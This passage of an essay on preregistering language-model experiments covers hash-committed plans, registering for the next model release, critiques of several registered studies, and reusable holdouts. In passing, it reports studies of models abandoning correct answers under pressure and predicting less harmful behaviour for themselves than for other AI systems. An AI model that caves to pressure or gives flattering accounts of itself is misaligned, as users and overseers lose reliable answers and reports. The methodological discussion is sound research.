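A file hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A researcher who has to keep the prompts private until the test can therefore publish their hash now and release the prompts later, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file has not changed. The researcher can't hash the weights of a closed model, so the plan can only record the version name and the dates of use.

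A hash doesn't show when the file was written, so the researcher has to post it somewhere with an independent clock. A commit date in a code repository isn't enough, because it comes from the researcher's own computer. The hash also doesn't show that the file was the only plan, since someone could hash ten plans and release the one that fits the results. Most importantly, it can't show that nobody ran the test earlier. A researcher could run the test on Monday, write a matching plan on Tuesday and register it on Wednesday, and the hash would still match the file.

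Thomas and colleagues think the main weakness of ordinary preregistration for language models is that anyone can run a released model before registering an analysis. In a medical trial, the data do not exist when the researchers register their plan. Thomas and colleagues' solution is to register the analysis for the first eligible model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tried this themselves on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, where the second day should be lower in calories about half the time. The team counted a prompt or setting as a successful "hack" if it made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories.

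On 25 March 2026 they registered 11 such configurations and the criteria for an eligible model. Grok 4.20 appeared six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the most recent earlier model, six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, hacks failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

Many of the diary hacks probably worked by luck. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration in the published table for that task, 44 (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Of those 44, 12 (27%) reached it again on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. For the reviews, 12% reached the threshold and 26% of those reached it again, so some of the bias persisted. The protocol still served its purpose, because p-hacking exploits lucky results. But a fresh set of diaries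 might have exposed most of them without a new model.

A steering vector fitted to one model can't simply be reused on the next, because the next model's activations are different. A researcher following this protocol would have to register the method for building the vector, and the claim would be about that method. For a claim about one particular vector, the closest equivalent is to have a colleague write new prompts after the plan is public. The colleague should write all 221 prompts and split them randomly between calibration and testing, so that the conformal check remains valid.

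### How registered studies fared

Readers can compare a plan with what the researchers did, even when the plan can't prove that nobody looked at the test prompts before it was written. Gringras makes the comparison easy by listing his registered tests next to the ones he ran.

His first hypothesis was that each model's median omission score exceeded 0.5. He had registered a test on the average score for each medical scenario, excluding empty answers. Instead, he tested individual responses and gave empty answers the worst score, 4. The results supported the hypothesis for all six models, with p-values below 0.0001. Under the registered analysis, they supported it for every model except GPT-5.2, which had a p-value of 0.08. The empty answers probably explain much of the difference, because excluding them lowers GPT-5.2's mean score from 1.13 to 0.64.

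Two other deviations affect more of the paper. The plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. The plan also required a comparison between the main scoring procedure and physicians, with a revision if they agreed too little. Gringras did not carry out that comparison. Only seven answers had scores from both, and on those the main procedure averaged 1.43, while the two physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used the more lenient rubric written for the judge models, so the gap doesn't show that the main procedure was wrong, but it is large enough that I would want the missing comparison before relying on the 0.38.

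Blandfort and Pawar kept much closer to their plan. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They developed their methods on one part of the data, wrote down 13 expected outcomes with numerical bounds, and then scored the test part once. Nine outcomes held, one held partially and three failed.

One of the failures concerned a method that predicts a model's behaviour from how it acts in artificial scenarios. Showing the exact evaluation questions to the program that wrote those scenarios raised the correlation with real behaviour by 0.22 on the development data, but changed it by −0.01 on the test data. In another failure, larger models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones. The interval for the difference, −0.12 to +0.17, was too wide for the registered margin of 0.05, so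 Blandfort and Pawar report a null result and do not claim equivalence.

Some of the bounds were loose. For example, one prediction was that models' direct descriptions of themselves would correlate with their behaviour at 0.17 or less, and the correlation in the test was 0.03. Nine out of 13 is therefore not a general estimate of how often such findings replicate.

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a system that decides whether to rely on a retrieved document or the language model's own knowledge. They saved their hypotheses in a hashed file, froze the system and ran it once on two outside datasets. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

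On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system scored −29.1 with a Llama model. This was 12 and 26 points better than two rival methods, but worse than a method that ignores the documents, which scored −9.5. On Housing Statute QA, a set of legal questions, the system scored 2.0 with a Qwen model, worse than the 11.4 from simply asking the model to read the documents.

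Anyone free to choose between the two datasets could have reported a clear success or a clear failure. Pham Van and Tran report both results in the body of the paper. In the abstract, they name only ClashEval and say that the gains "vanish" when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, although the system did worse than the simpler method on the legal questions. They also call this test "Lockbox v3", which implies earlier versions whose results a reader would want to see.

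The plan had a disadvantage for them as well. Their system requires an estimate of how often the documents are right. They had registered 25%, but the true figure for ClashEval was about 11%. They kept 25% for the headline score, although the system's confidence was better calibrated at the true figure.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* has the strictest treatment of a deviation. It describes four registered studies of harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits and parsing rules around an unchanged model. The researchers registered the fourth study on OSF but did not commit hashes of the exact text sent to the model before the first replication call, so readers can't check that the text stayed the same. The paper therefore presents all the fourth study's results as descriptive.

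The same paper describes a kind of error that no plan prevents. In the case that prompted the work, the program was sending the model the reference answers along with the questions. Repeating the evaluation on new data did not reveal this, because every request contained the same error. When the researchers deliberately added defects to their evaluations, replication through the same program reproduced the false result in 9 of 20 cases. Before freezing the plan, the researcher should read the exact text that the model receives for some of the tuning prompts.

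### Using the test prompts again

After the test, the researcher will probably want to improve the steering vector and try again. If the first result guides the changes, the 122 prompts become tuning prompts, and later results on them will have the same selection bias.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to reuse a test set safely. A program keeps the test data hidden and computes each quantity the researcher requests, such as how much a given vector lowers agreement, on both the tuning and the test data. If the two results are close, it returns the tuning result, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, the researcher needs new data.

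The noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single item, which makes the estimate less precise when the test set is small. Replacing one of the 122 prompts can change the average difference by up to 2/122, or 0.016. Noise with a standard deviation three times that size, about 0.05, would be twice the standard error of the test itself. The researcher also can't read the test answers, which rules out most of the checks that reveal a faulty scorer. The method is better suited to test sets with many thousands of items.

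A simpler arrangement works for a few attempts. A colleague holds the test prompts and tells the researcher only whether each vector passed, and the researcher stops at the first pass. Until then, the researcher learns only that every earlier vector failed, so there is only one possible sequence of vectors to test. Testing up to five vectors, each at the 1% level, keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, however the researcher chooses the next vector after a failure.

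Reusing test sets has done less harm than feared, at least when the sets are large. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had been reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and those with the highest original scores did not lose the most. They probably would have if their scores had come from overfitting. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions.

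These results don't transfer to a test with 122 prompts. An accuracy of 90% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the best of 100 useless variants would gain less than one point by chance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* cites work by Hu and Tang on programs that repeatedly change a system and keep any change that raises its score. When the programs used 16 items to select changes, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new data, and the gap was far smaller with 256 items. A researcher who has about a hundred prompts and wants to detect effects of a few percentage points should write new prompts for each important claim and move the old ones to the tuning set.

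### Exploratory work

Some researchers object that preregistration suits only those who already know what they are looking for. Much work on interventions starts with someone reading answers and noticing something odd. Pope and colleagues' search for unexpected side effects, for example, would make little sense if they had to list the side effects first. A plan can also commit researchers to an analysis they later discover is poor. And since anyone can secretly run a released model before registering, registration may make work look more credible than it is.

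But a plan limits only what the researcher can call confirmed. After the main test, the researcher can still read all 2,440 answers, divide the prompts by topic and report anything interesting as exploratory. If the planned analysis turns out to be flawed, the researcher can report it next to a better one and explain the change. Pope and colleagues did not need to predict their side effects, because they tested each description on held-out answers by a fixed procedure. Confirmation is also easier here than in most sciences. A psychologist has to recruit new participants to check a surprising pattern, while a researcher with a language model only has to write new prompts. The possibility of secret runs is a good reason to use new prompts, but not to go without a plan.

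The harder problem is keeping exploratory results labelled as exploratory wherever they are reported. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI systems in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They added this analysis after opening the test data, and in the body of the paper they describe it as "descriptive" and not preregistered, which amounts to labelling it exploratory. In the abstract, they call it "one robust effect" and don't mention when they added it. The finding may well be right, since its interval runs from −0.19 to −0.11 and a related registered prediction held. But someone who read only the abstract would take it for a confirmed result.
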